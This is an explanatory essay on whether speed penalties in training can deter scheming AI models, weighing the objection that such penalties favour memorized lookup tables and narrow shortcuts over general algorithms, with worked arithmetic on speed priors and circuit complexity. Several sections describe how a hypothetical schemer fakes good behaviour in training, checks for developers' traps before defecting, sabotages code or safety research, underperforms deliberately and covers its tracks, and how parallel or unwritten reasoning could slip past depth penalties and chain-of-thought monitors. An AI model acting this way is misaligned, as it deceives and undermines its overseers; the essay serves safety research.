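# Do speed penalties make AI models memorize instead of reason? An objection to using time pressure against scheming

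## What is a speed penalty, and why would anyone use one against scheming?

A speed penalty is any training pressure that makes an AI model's solution score worse the more computation it uses when it runs. Engineers may want one because a model that computes less is cheaper to run and answers sooner. Some AI safety researchers want one because they worry about schemers, models that behave well in training as a strategy to protect goals their developers would not accept. This strategy takes extra thought, so if extra thought lowers a model's score, training should be less likely to produce a schemer. Critics reply that the same pressure rewards memorization.

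### Choosing between solutions that fit equally well

These models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They run the network on some examples, measure how far its outputs fall short, shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall, and repeat, often more than a million times. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. Gradient descent finds weights that do well on the training examples, and usually a great many other settings would have done as well.

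*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose every training image shows either a blue figure of one shape or a red figure of another, and a network has to tell the two classes apart. It could get a perfect score by using either colour or shape, and swapping the colours shows which rule it learned. According to Hubinger, the network always learns colour. Researchers call this kind of tendency an inductive bias, or a prior. It comes from something in the training process other than the data, and it makes some solutions that fit the data more likely than others.

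Scheming poses the same problem with higher stakes. Here, a model is honest if it does its task because the task is its goal. A competent schemer gives the same answers as an honest model throughout training, because that is its strategy. The training examples therefore can't separate the two, so anything that favors one over the other must come from the inductive biases. Hubinger admits that researchers understand these biases poorly, but he analyses two that he thinks are almost certainly at work.

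One is a bias towards simplicity, called a simplicity prior, which favours programs with a short description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to write the program down, including any data stored in it. The other is a bias towards speed, called a speed prior, which favours programs that do little computation when they run. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber coined the name "speed prior" for one particular formula, but the literature on scheming uses it for the whole class. A short program can need a lot of computation, so the two biases can favour different programs.

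According to Hubinger, a preference for simple models favors schemers, while a speed penalty favors honest models. An honest model has to store in its weights a specification of what its developers want, which may be complicated. A schemer can have any long-term goal, even a very simple one. It can work out what its developers want each time it runs, using the general knowledge of the world that every capable model needs anyway. The schemer is therefore simpler to specify but takes longer to run.

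### What a schemer has to think about

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a book-length report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest account of the speed argument. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is trained with standard methods, is goal-directed, understands its own situation and performs somewhat above human level. One of his main reasons for not going higher is that schemers must do extra thinking.

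He divides the thinking into three kinds. In the first, the model reasons backwards from a long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training now, which involves predicting what will happen to its goals if it doesn't.

Then it has to check whether it's time to stop pretending to cooperate. Carlsmith expects this to take more thought than the decision, at least for models only somewhat better than humans. Developers set traps, such as fake chances to escape, and a schemer that falls for one gives itself away. Carlsmith compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police control much of the news and keep staging fake opportunities. A model that checks too little gets caught, while one that checks too much has less thought left for its task and scores lower.

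The last kind is optional. A schemer may work against its developers while still under their control, for example by slipping hidden weaknesses into code or deliberately underperforming in safety research. It then has to cover its tracks by inventing excuses and keeping its stories consistent under scrutiny. In Carlsmith's comparison, a saboteur on the Manhattan Project, unlike a spy, could not simply act like a loyal employee. A cautious schemer can avoid this work by holding off on sabotage, but it then helps its developers in the meantime.

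An honest model doesn't need this extra reasoning. A literature review, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, explains why by comparing two kinds of worker who are given a job by their boss. One wants to do the job and thinks about nothing else. The other wonders why he is doing it, notices that good work will impress the boss's boss, and ends up planning to take the boss's place. The second worker has more thoughts per job done, so a preference for speed works against him. But it would not by itself distinguish a well-meaning model from one that pursues only a high training score, because both get straight to work.

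How much extra reasoning scheming takes is in dispute. Carlsmith reports that the people most worried about schemers tend to think it takes very little, because a model can easily notice that behaving well is to its advantage, and a sophisticated one would see through human traps without much effort. He grants that deception takes little effort when the deceiver is far cleverer than the deceived, as when an adult bluffs children in a game. He is less convinced that scheming would be easy for models closer to human level.

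### Ten steps in ten thousand

Carlsmith estimates how much extra computation scheming takes by imagining a network of 1,000 layers. Each layer does one stage of the arithmetic, using the output of the layer before, so the number of layers limits how many steps of thought can follow one another. He supposes that the network can do fewer than 10,000 such serial steps per input, that deciding to play along takes at least ten of them, and that the model does nothing towards its actual task until it has decided. The schemer therefore uses roughly 0.1% of its computation (ten steps out of 10,000) on a decision that an honest model can skip.

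The schemer's extra reasoning has to be weighed against whatever it saves by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with a trillion parameters that uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. The schemer would save less than that, because it also has to understand honesty to imitate it. It saves only the parameters needed to make the concept its goal, which he estimates at about 50 in another toy calculation. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal.

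He also calls this "only a very initial and hazy calculation", and its assumptions bias the result in different directions.

The ten steps cover only the decision to play along. Checking for opportunities and covering tracks would take more steps, so the true figure is higher. The share also depends on the number of layers. At ten steps per layer, Carlsmith's schemer uses one layer in a thousand, or 0.1%. He notes that GPT-4 supposedly had about 120 layers, and one layer in 120 is about 0.8%.

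It is also unclear what counts as a step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the longest chain of operations inside Google's Gemma 3 models between one written word fragment and the next, from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives 21,235 for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B. These figures are near Carlsmith's 10,000, but they count elementary operations such as a single addition or multiplication, and ten additions are almost certainly too few for a network to conclude that it should behave well. If each step of reasoning took 100 elementary operations, to pick an illustrative number, ten steps would use nearly 9% of the upper bound for the largest Gemma 3 model.

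Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Networks do many computations in parallel, so a model that worked out its strategy in one part while doing the task in the rest would lose far less than a thousandth of its computation, a point Carlsmith credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A model with some form of memory might also decide once and store the conclusion instead of working it out again on every input. And the final comparison assumes that a percent of computation matters as much as a percent of parameters. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange if 0.0001% of the parameters counted for more than 0.1% of the computation, which seems fair, but he does not claim to know how to convert one into the other, and he invites readers who know more about network design to attempt a better estimate.

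### Making the cost bigger on purpose

Even if the figure is right, a thousandth is a small handicap, and training may not correct it. Carlsmith uses "slack" for the degree to which training leaves small losses of performance uncorrected. In a training run with a lot of slack, a 0.1% handicap could easily matter less than mundane factors, such as how early the developers stop training or how much room they give the model for notes. The speed argument would then be a reason to expect only slightly fewer schemers.

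Carlsmith lists some ways, which he considers fairly straightforward, to deliberately make the extra reasoning that scheming requires a greater disadvantage. Developers could put models under more time pressure or limit their access to computing power. They could make their traps more sophisticated, so that a schemer has to think harder to recognise them. They could also force models to plan in text that people can read, instead of inside the network.

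The last measure works somewhat differently from the others. Today's language models commonly write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before they answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this text as a bottleneck in transformers, the standard design for such models, because each pass through the network can do only so many steps in sequence, and any longer line of reasoning has to go through the written words. The less a model can do between words, the more of its scheming has to appear in the text, where a monitor might catch it. This may not hold for later designs. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) estimates that the amount of sequential reasoning a model can do without writing it down would grow only slowly as standard transformers get bigger, but could jump in designs that reason without words.

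Others have proposed building the penalty into the training procedure. Paul Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, suggests starting with a very small computation limit and raising it slowly until some model does the task well. A model that can only just do the task within the limit should have little computation left for scheming, though he adds that nothing guarantees this. An anonymous post from the same year, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, proposes nearly the same procedure. Carlsmith is more guarded. He says a modest emphasis on speed might be enough if scheming's disadvantage in speed is much larger than its advantage in simplicity, but some of the measures on his list come close to just using less capable models.

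A speed penalty applies to all of a model's computation, whether the model uses it to scheme or to get the answer right. If training leaves differences of less than 1% uncorrected and the penalty handicaps scheming by only 0.1%, developers would have to make the penalty ten times larger for the handicap to matter. That would also penalize careful work on the task ten times as much. The objection is that a speed penalty strong enough to weed out scheming may also be strong enough to favour memorized answers over real methods, and a model that depends on memorized answers will fail on questions unlike those it met in training.

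A child who has memorized the times table up to ten has a lookup table, a solution that stores an answer for each input it has seen and retrieves it. She can answer seven times eight at once. Long multiplication is a general algorithm, a compact procedure that computes the answer for any valid input, seen or unseen. It takes longer, but it works for 47 times 86 and for numbers nobody has multiplied before. Between the two are tricks such as adding a zero to multiply by ten, or halving a number and then multiplying by ten to multiply it by five. A collection of these is a bundle of heuristics, many narrow rules that each cover some inputs and together give good answers on familiar ones.

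Suppose a class takes a timed test made up entirely of products from the multiplication table. The child who knows the table and the child who works out each product on paper both get full marks, but the first finishes first and the second finishes last. If the teacher takes points off for time, the child who knows the table scores higher, and nobody could tell from the scores that she would be lost on 47 times 86. That problem is out-of-distribution for her, meaning that it differs in kind from anything she practised on.

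The slower child's method, like the schemer Hubinger describes, takes little space to write down and a long time to run. In the talk where he set out the case that schemers are slow, Hubinger also remarked that almost every prior people design to solve the problem ends up favouring something like lookup tables.

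## Why would a strong speed penalty favour a lookup table over an algorithm?

If training scores solutions only by how many steps they take, the best one computes every answer in advance, stores them all and looks them up when needed. This uses a lot of memory, but the penalty applies only to computation.

Hubinger made this objection at length in 2022, in *Musings on the Speed Prior*. He was responding to a proposal about a related problem, how to train a model to report what it knows instead of what a human judge would conclude from the same evidence. Its proponents hoped that a penalty on computation would favour the honest reporter, because simulating a human's whole chain of inference looks like more work than reading off an answer the model already has. Hubinger argued that if developers put a strong enough penalty on running time or serial depth (the longest chain of steps that have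 to follow one another), they just get a table that memorizes everything. To avoid the table, they have to mix in a preference for short programs, the same preference that made schemers look likely in the first place.

A commenter on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* goes further, claiming that a pure speed prior doesn't generalize at all and probably gives a binary search tree over the training data. A binary search tree is a table arranged so that each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries. Ten comparisons are enough to find one entry among a thousand, and twenty to find one among a million, so a table can grow enormously and still be fast.

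### Unrolled loops and bouncing spheres

Hubinger also gives examples less extreme than a table, such as what he calls loop inlining. A program that adds two long numbers can go column by column, repeating the same few instructions until the digits run out. Each round includes extra steps, such as checking whether any columns are left. A programmer can avoid those steps by writing the instructions out once for every column. If the longest sum in training has eight columns, eight copies are enough to get every training example right, but a sum with nine columns will come out wrong.

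His other example is a simulation of perfect spheres bouncing around inside a cube. In the training data, most spheres only hit their near neighbours. A simplicity prior should still lead to a general rule for collisions between any two spheres, because a rule that singles out neighbours is longer. A speed prior favours the neighbour rule, because the program can then skip every check between spheres that never meet in training. Once the spheres mix, those the program doesn't check pass through each other.

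Suppose there are 100 spheres, each with six neighbours. They form 4,950 pairs, but only 300 of those are neighbours, so a program that uses the shortcut and checks only those 300 does 94% less work.

Neither of these programs is a lookup table. The sphere program works for new positions and speeds, as long as the spheres keep the same neighbours. In reply to his own objection, Hubinger similarly expects that, with a penalty on the total number of operations, the program would handle collisions at new positions within a local region, so it could generalize somewhat. These programs lose any abilities that the training data never required.

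### How strong is strong enough?

The table costs more room and the algorithm costs more time, so the choice between them depends on how the training process trades one against the other. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* calls this an exchange rate. Let w be the number of bits of description length that count as much as one extra step of computation. Then:

cost = description bits + w × steps

Training picks whichever solution has the lower cost, assuming both fit the training data equally well. The table is cheaper when

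table bits + w × table steps < algorithm bits + w × algorithm steps

Moving the bits to one side and the steps to the other gives the crossover:

w > (table bits − algorithm bits) / (algorithm steps − table steps)

The numerator is the number of extra bits the table needs, and the denominator is the number of steps it saves. If the penalty per step, measured in bits, is larger than this fraction, it favours the table.

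Multiplying two 8-bit numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, is a simple example. The sizes and step counts here are invented but roughly realistic. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 different pairs of numbers with their products. A lookup table needs 32 bits for each entry, 8 for each factor and 16 for the product, so the whole table takes 32,000 bits. A lookup takes 20 steps, two for each of ten comparisons. The general algorithm takes 1,000 bits to write down and 200 steps to run.

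The table needs 31,000 more bits than the algorithm but takes 180 fewer steps, so their totals are equal when the speed penalty w is 31,000 / 180, or about 172 bits per step. The algorithm has the lower total at w = 100 (21,000 bits against 34,000), and the table has the lower total at w = 200 (36,000 against 41,000).

The winning table covers 1.5% of the 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit numbers. It has no answer for the rest, and as in the timed test, the training scores would not show this gap.

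The comparison leaves out solutions that combine memory with a general procedure. Long multiplication, as taught in school, uses a small memorized table for single digits and a general procedure for combining the results. A program can do the same with 8-bit numbers by splitting each one into two 4-bit halves and looking up the products of the halves. There are 256 such products, at 8 bits each, so the table takes about 2,000 bits. If the whole program takes 3,000 bits and runs in 60 steps, it beats the pure algorithm once w passes about 14 and beats the full table until w reaches 725. Across that range, which includes the earlier crossover of 172, the best-scoring of the three solutions relies partly on memory and still gets every possible pair right.

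A reply to the commenter makes a similar point using the board game Go. It concedes that an extreme speed prior is degenerate, but argues that in a fixed amount of time, a program with good learned heuristics plays much better than one that reasons from the rules alone. Those heuristics are a step towards a lookup table, which the reply says is sometimes fine. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* also points out that a speed prior never acts alone in practice, because neural network training has a built-in simplicity bias. A mixture of the two can keep a good deal of generality.

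However, the narrow shortcuts need a much weaker penalty than the full table does. In the sphere example, a fixed list of the 300 neighbouring pairs would take about 4,200 bits, at 7 bits for each sphere's number. The list saves 4,650 checks every time the simulation moves forward. If each check counts as one step, the list wins once the penalty exceeds about 0.9 bits per step for a simulation of a single moment, and the threshold is lower for a longer simulation. That is nearly 200 times weaker than the penalty that makes the multiplication table win.

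A better program could stay correct by updating its list of neighbours as the spheres move, as physics simulations commonly do. This would take a modest number of extra steps. But if the neighbours never change in the training data, updating the list doesn't improve the score, and a strong enough speed penalty removes it.

The objection is harder to avoid than the word "table" suggests. Developers could set a penalty well below the level that produces full memorization and still get a model with the equivalent of a fixed list of neighbours.

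### What varied data can fix

Hubinger's main reply to his own objection is that the size of the problem is unclear, especially if the training data is diverse and the prior mixes speed with simplicity. If the data included plenty of examples of spheres mixing, he says, the model should be able to learn the full task.

Varied data helps because every new example adds an entry to the table and nothing to the algorithm. With 10,000 multiplication pairs instead of 1,000, the table grows to 320,000 bits. If a lookup still takes 20 steps, the crossover rises to 319,000 / 180, or about 1,772 bits per step. The speed penalty then has to be ten times stronger before the table wins, and the winning table also covers 15% of all possible pairs instead of 1.5%. With 31 pairs or fewer, the table is both shorter and faster than the algorithm, so it wins even without a speed penalty.

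Varied data also rules out narrow rules by including situations in which they fail. A program with a fixed list of neighbours stays accurate as long as the neighbours don't change. When they do, it makes mistakes in training, and its speed no longer makes up for them if training punishes mistakes heavily. Adding a single kind of example can be enough, provided the shortcut fails on it. Ten thousand more simulations in which the spheres stay near home would not help. Developers can only include the situations they think of, so some shortcuts may go untested.

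Diverse tasks may also bring back the risk of deception. When tasks are too varied for a model to store a method for each, a fast solution may be a model that searches for a suitable method each time it runs. Hubinger argues that the quickest search finds whichever method is easiest to reach, which is likely to be a simple one rather than the fastest. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* repeats the argument and concludes that the speed prior then largely turns back into a simplicity prior, which can restore the risk. Hubinger answers that a simplicity prior has a version of the same problem, since the simplest search needn't use the same standard of simplicity as the training process that produced it.

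The argument for using a speed penalty against scheming may also imply that the penalty favours lookup tables. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* argues that a speed penalty favours honest models over schemers because storing a fact usually takes less computation than deriving it again by search, which has to consider several candidates before settling on one. But this reasoning doesn't depend on what the fact is. If storing the developers' goal takes less computation than deriving it, storing the product of 47 and 86 may also take less computation than calculating it.

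### The original speed priors charge much less for time

In the formula above, the time penalty is linear, so a hundred extra steps add a hundred times the penalty of one. The formulas that gave speed priors their name instead penalize the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling of the running time adds the same penalty.

The idea comes from a search method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces it with a simple case. Suppose two programs might solve a problem, and nobody knows which is faster. Running both at half speed until one finishes takes at most twice as long as the faster program would take alone. Levin's search extends this to every possible program. Since there are infinitely many, they can't all get equal shares of the time, so a program of L bits gets a share of 1/2^L.

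A program of L bits gets a 1/2^L share of the search's steps, so if it needs t steps, it finishes after about t × 2^L steps of the whole search. The base-2 logarithm of t × 2^L is L + log t, which is the program's score in Levin's scheme. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the search as going through programs in increasing order of this score. Doubling the running time adds one to the score, the same as adding one bit to the program.

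Schmidhuber turned this into a prior in *The Speed Prior* (2002). His overview *The New AI* describes it as a random process that writes and runs a program, tossing a coin each time the program reaches its step limit. Heads doubles the limit and tails ends the run. A program that takes twice as long needs one more heads, so it is half as likely to finish.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) showed in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of length L that runs for t steps a weight of 1/(t × 2^(2L)). This is a penalty of 2L + log₂ t bits, so the prior is even harder on long programs than Levin's formula, which counts length only once. They also proposed a variant with a weight of 1/(t × 2^L), which matches Levin's formula exactly.

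Here are the multiplication example's 1,000-pair table and general algorithm under each rule:

| Rule for the cost | Lookup table | General algorithm | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits + 200 × steps | 36,000 | 41,000 | Table |
| Bits + 100 × steps | 34,000 | 21,000 | Algorithm |
| Bits + log of steps (Levin) | 32,004 | 1,008 | Algorithm |
| 2 × bits + log of steps (Schmidhuber) | 64,004 | 2,008 | Algorithm |

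Under the logarithmic rules, the algorithm easily beats the table. Being ten times slower adds only a little over three bits to its total. Under Levin's rule, the algorithm would have to run 2^31,000 times as long as the table before the table had the lower total. The sphere shortcut also loses, because cutting the number of checks by a factor of 16.5 saves about four bits, while its list of neighbours adds 4,200 bits.

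Filan and colleagues also proved that priors of this kind can learn general rules. If a program can compute an endless sequence of bits in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits, then the number of mistakes made by a predictor based on either prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. Going from a thousand bits to a million roughly doubles the limit on mistakes. A predictor that had only memorized the earlier bits would have to guess each new one, and would get about half of them wrong on a sequence with as many ones as zeros.

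The proof concerns idealized predictors that nobody could build. Filan and colleagues show that neither prior can be approximated closely in polynomial time on every input. Training a neural network by gradient descent is also a different process. Schmidhuber reports in *The New AI* that a similar search method generalized extremely well on several toy problems, better than the neural network methods of the time. But he was assessing his own work, and toy problems are weak evidence about large models.

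The proofs also use machines that need time to read a large table, which the multiplication example leaves out. These machines read their program from a one-way tape, one bit at a time, so a 32,000-bit program needs at least 32,000 steps. If the machine had to answer just one multiplication question, the table would be slower than the algorithm as well as longer, and no value of w could make the penalty favour it. Over a thousand questions, the reading would add only 32 steps to each, and if a lookup still took 20 steps, the table would be faster again. The claim that tables are fast assumes that a model can hold a lot of data without spending time reading it all on every run.

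So, at least with numbers like these, Hubinger's objection applies only to penalties much harsher than the original speed priors. But those harsher penalties are the ones that might affect scheming. If a schemer uses 0.1% more computation than an honest model, as in Carlsmith's estimate, a logarithmic penalty adds only about 0.0014 bits.

The rising limits on computation that Colognese and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* propose are harsher than a linear penalty. In the multiplication example, such a limit would reach 20 steps long before it reached 200. At 20 steps, a model with enough room to store the table would answer all 1,000 training pairs correctly, and developers who judged it on those pairs would stop raising the limit. If they tested it on randomly chosen pairs, it would fail on about 98% of them, and they would know to raise the limit further.

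### Does the human brain show that speed priors can generalize?

Hubinger also discusses two pieces of evidence from outside computer science, one of which comes from physics and counts against speed priors. The Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them, fits on a single page, but simulating what it predicts takes enormous computation. Physicists know many approximations that give nearly the same results much faster, and Hubinger sees no evidence that nature uses any of them. A preference for fast programs would therefore have been a bad guide to the laws of physics.

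Schmidhuber drew the opposite conclusion from his prior. In *The New AI* he assumed that some process computes the universe and that fast computations are more likely. From this he predicted that large-scale quantum computers would not work well, because they would need too much computation.

Hubinger doesn't think the physics argument settles the question for the tasks people care about. Most of these involve living things such as people and animals, which evolution selected to save energy. Computing less saves energy, so a speed prior might predict their behaviour well.

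The human brain is the best reason to doubt that speed priors always generalize badly. Compared with a computer, a brain has a huge amount of quickly accessible memory, but its steps are very slow. It can store information easily, but long chains of reasoning take it a lot of time. If the brain's design amounts to a prior over what people can learn, that prior strongly favours speed. Yet people cope with unfamiliar situations well enough to do science.

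Hubinger accepts only part of this argument. He considers it a reasonably strong case that a speed prior could be competitive on complex tasks, since brains clearly are. But he stresses that this is only a possibility, because nobody knows how much of the brain's success comes from its preference for speed rather than its other features. He also doubts that the brain's prior would be desirable without the particular hard-coded features that give people human values. An AI model could share the brain's preference for speed without having those features.

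The comparison also leaves out how people get past their own limits. The child who works out 47 times 86 writes the intermediate results on paper and takes one slow step after another. Many adults who know the method would struggle without paper. People's ability to generalize depends partly on being allowed to take longer, which a strong speed penalty would discourage.

The effect of a speed penalty also depends on whether it limits sequential steps or total operations. A commenter on Hubinger's post notes that the brain is surprisingly shallow but very wide. Neurons fire slowly and people respond quickly, so few steps can happen in sequence, but billions of neurons can work at once. Such a system would be penalized heavily for its total operations but very little for its sequential steps.

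## Does it matter whether time, depth or total computation is penalised?

The arithmetic so far has counted steps on a machine that does one thing at a time, but neural networks do many things at once. The literature on scheming uses "speed" in several senses. The penalties Hubinger discusses in *Musings on the Speed Prior* include ones on a program's running time and on a circuit's size or depth. Developers of language models can also penalize the tokens (word fragments) a model writes before it answers. A lookup table incurs almost no penalty under some of these measures and a large one under others.

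### Average time and worst-case time

A program takes longer on some inputs than on others, so a time penalty has to combine many running times into one number, usually the average or the maximum. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* argues for the average, because penalising the maximum doesn't discourage scheming on easy inputs. If the hardest task takes 200 steps and an easy one takes 50, a schemer can plot for 150 steps during the easy task without raising the maximum.

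The choice also affects memorization. In the earlier multiplication example, the general algorithm takes 200 steps. Suppose 100 common pairs of numbers make up 90% of the training data. A program could first look in a small table of those pairs, which takes about 14 steps, and calculate only when the lookup fails. It takes 34 steps on average (14, plus 200 a tenth of the time) but 214 in the worst case. A penalty on average time therefore favours this program over the general algorithm, while a penalty on worst-case time does the reverse.

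The mixture still gets every pair right, so storing common answers is a fairly harmless way to save time. But a table of all 1,000 training pairs takes 20 steps on each pair, so a strong enough penalty of either kind still selects the table.

### Circuit size

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines bits into a new bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures total computation. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the circuit version of serial depth.

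A circuit has no separate memory, so a stored table must be built from gates. In the table of 1,000 products, each entry needs 15 two-input AND gates to check whether all 16 input bits match. Combining the matching entries into an answer takes about 8,000 OR gates if half of the stored answer bits are 1. The total is roughly 23,000 gates, though sharing gates between entries would reduce it. A circuit for the schoolbook method takes only about 320 gates and handles all 65,536 pairs, so a penalty on circuit size strongly favours the algorithm.

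Most functions have no such compact circuit. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost all yes-or-no functions of n bits need at least about 2^n/n gates, and in 1958 Oleg Lupanov showed that no function needs much more than that. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) proves both.

Shannon's argument works by counting. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so picking out one such function takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each answer. Describing a circuit means giving each gate's type and its two inputs. In a circuit of about 52,000 gates (2^20/20), this takes roughly 20 bits per gate, after allowing for the fact that the gates can be listed in any order. The whole circuit therefore takes about a million bits to describe, about as many as the full table of answers. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) makes the general point that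 circuits of this size achieve essentially no compression.

This is what Hubinger means when he says that circuit size contains its own simplicity prior. The number of gates is a kind of description length, so a penalty on size also penalizes everything the circuit stores.

Hubinger also sees a technical advantage in penalising circuit size. Infinitely many programs finish within ten steps, since a program can contain any amount of code that it never runs. A prior based only on running time would have to give all of these programs the same weight, and the weights would add up to infinity. The prior therefore also needs a penalty on length, and someone has to choose how to weight the two. Only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates, so a prior on circuit size doesn't need a second term. For this reason, Hubinger considers circuit size the best way to avoid the tuning problem,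 though he says it isn't clear why the balance it strikes between length and running time would be the right one for preventing deception.

Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, show that a preference for small circuits can generalize. Their predictor guesses a function's answers in order, each time using the smallest circuit that fits the answers so far. Each mistake forces the smallest fitting circuit to grow by at least one gate, so the predictor can't make more mistakes than there are gates in the smallest circuit for the whole function.

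Parity is the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A circuit of 76 gates, of the type Wyeth and Sturtivant use, can answer it for 20 bits. The predictor would make at most 76 mistakes over all 1,048,576 strings, not counting cases where equally small circuits disagree. However, nobody knows an efficient way to find the smallest circuit, and training a network by gradient descent doesn't find it.

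Penalising circuit size also does little to prevent narrow rules such as Hubinger's sphere shortcut, though it does get rid of big tables. A circuit has no loops, so it can't reuse the same gates to check one pair of spheres after another, and a general simulation of 100 spheres needs separate gates for all 4,950 pairs. Wyeth and Sturtivant note that a short program can turn into a very large circuit if it runs for a long time. A circuit that covers only the 300 neighbouring pairs is far smaller, and it doesn't need a stored list of neighbours because its wiring determines which spheres it compares.

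### Depth, and the parity of 20 bits

An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and a tree of these gates can compute the parity of 20 bits. Ten gates combine the 20 bits into ten, then five more leave five, and so on until one bit remains. The tree has 19 gates on five levels. Each exclusive-or gate can be built from three AND and OR gates on two levels, so the same tree takes 57 of those gates on ten levels, if inverting a bit is free.

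Now suppose that a circuit may have only two levels of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs. The obvious solution has one AND gate for every string with an odd number of 1s, and a single OR gate that outputs 1 if any of them matches. This is a lookup table with 524,288 AND gates, half the number of possible strings.

No smaller two-level formula of this type exists. Changing any one of the 20 bits changes the parity, but an AND gate that ignored a bit would give the same answer for both values of that bit. Each AND gate therefore has to check all 20 bits and can recognize only one string.

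The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that the problem goes beyond two levels. According to his theorem, for any fixed depth d of at least 2, a circuit of AND and OR gates that computes parity needs at least

2^(c × n^(1/(d−1)))

gates once the number of bits n is large enough, where c is a constant that depends on d. Xu's version comes with a construction that nearly matches this limit, so the bound is close to the best possible. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) has since given a proof that a computer can check line by line. In Håstad's *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, one consequence is that the depth has to grow with the number of bits if the size is to stay manageable, at a rate of about log n / log log n.

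A tree of 999 exclusive-or gates on ten levels can compute the parity of 1,000 bits. The formula gives over three billion gates for a circuit with three levels of AND and OR gates, taking c as 1 for illustration.

The theorem is much less informative about small inputs. For 20 bits, adding a third level greatly reduces the number of gates needed. One three-level circuit splits the bits into five groups of four. For each group, it uses eight OR gates to test whether the parity is odd and another eight to test whether it is even, 80 in all. Sixteen AND gates cover the combinations of group parities that give an odd total, and a final OR gate combines them. This circuit has 97 gates and computes parity correctly for every string.

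A mild depth penalty would therefore not lead to memorization here, because it would favour the 97-gate circuit over the tree, both of which work on every string. A harsher penalty can lead to memorization if the model sees only some of the strings in training. With 1,000 training strings, about half of them odd, a two-level table needs only about 500 gates. If the penalty for one extra level is greater than the penalty for about 400 gates, it favours the table. The table would answer "even" for every odd string it had not seen, so it would be wrong on about half of new strings.

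A penalty on depth alone has no such threshold, because the size of the table doesn't matter. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* therefore predicts that it would produce circuits that store the results of deep calculations for every training case. But the post also notes that calculations off the longest path add nothing to the penalty. A circuit of depth ten can run a separate calculation of depth nine that feeds straight into the output, and removing that calculation would not reduce the penalty.

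This weakens the case for using a depth penalty against scheming, because a schemer that works out its strategy in parallel with the task, a possibility Greenblatt raised, may add no depth. A penalty on total computation would still apply to the extra reasoning.

### How deep is a lookup table?

The two-level table assumes gates with unlimited inputs. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* objects to Hubinger's claim that a strong depth penalty always leads to a table, because with ordinary small gates a table has depth too. The table has to narrow down its entries, and each level can only halve or double the number of entries it handles, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. The commenter gives the example of returning the last bit of an input, which a circuit can do at a fixed depth however long the input is, making it shallower than any large table.

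Parity is another example. With two-input gates, checking 20 bits takes five levels and combining 524,288 matches takes 19 more, so the full table has 24 levels, while the tree has ten. Even the partial table of 1,000 strings needs 14.

Hubinger replies that he assumes the intended function is deeper than this, which he calls a very mild assumption for any realistic task. The assumption holds for multiplication. The table of 1,000 products needs about 13 levels, four to check the input and nine to combine the matches, while the schoolbook circuit needs 30 to 40 and faster designs need around 20. Growing the table from a thousand entries to a trillion adds only about 30 levels, so on a task that needs hundreds of steps of reasoning, the table would still be shallower.

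The commenter proposes including the length of the wires. A circuit would have to fit into physical space, gates and wires couldn't overlap, and a signal would take longer to travel along a longer wire. In time t a signal can reach a volume proportional to t³, so the time needed to reach any entry in a table grows with the cube root of the table's size. If heat also has to escape through the surface, the commenter argues, fewer gates fit within reach and the time grows with the square root instead. Ignoring constant factors, a table of a trillion entries would take 10,000 units of time under the cube-root rule and a million under the square-root rule, compared with about 40 levels if wire length is ignored.

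*The complexity of multilayer d-dimensional circuits* (2021) reports that flat circuits whose wires may not cross need on the order of 2^n gates for the hardest functions of n inputs, more than Lupanov's 2^n/n for unrestricted circuits. Restricting the layout therefore does increase the number of gates needed for large stored functions.

Hubinger asks the commenter how this differs from a penalty on circuit size. The commenter replies that the two are related, but a size penalty does not count wires or the crowding between them. It would favour one tangled circuit over two separate circuits that together have one more gate. The wire-length penalty would tend to favour the two separate circuits because their wires are shorter, and would usually favour a much shallower circuit even if it were slightly larger. The commenter suspects that this would lead to better-structured solutions but admits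 that the intuition is untested. The proposal is also far from being a training method, because developers would need a way to measure wire lengths inside a trained network, where nothing corresponds to them very clearly.

### Tokens

A language model runs its entire network once for each token it produces. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* bases a speed penalty on these repeated runs, in which a model can write notes for itself and use them on the next run. The total computation is roughly the size of the network times the number of runs. Developers could limit the number of runs or penalize the average number a model uses.

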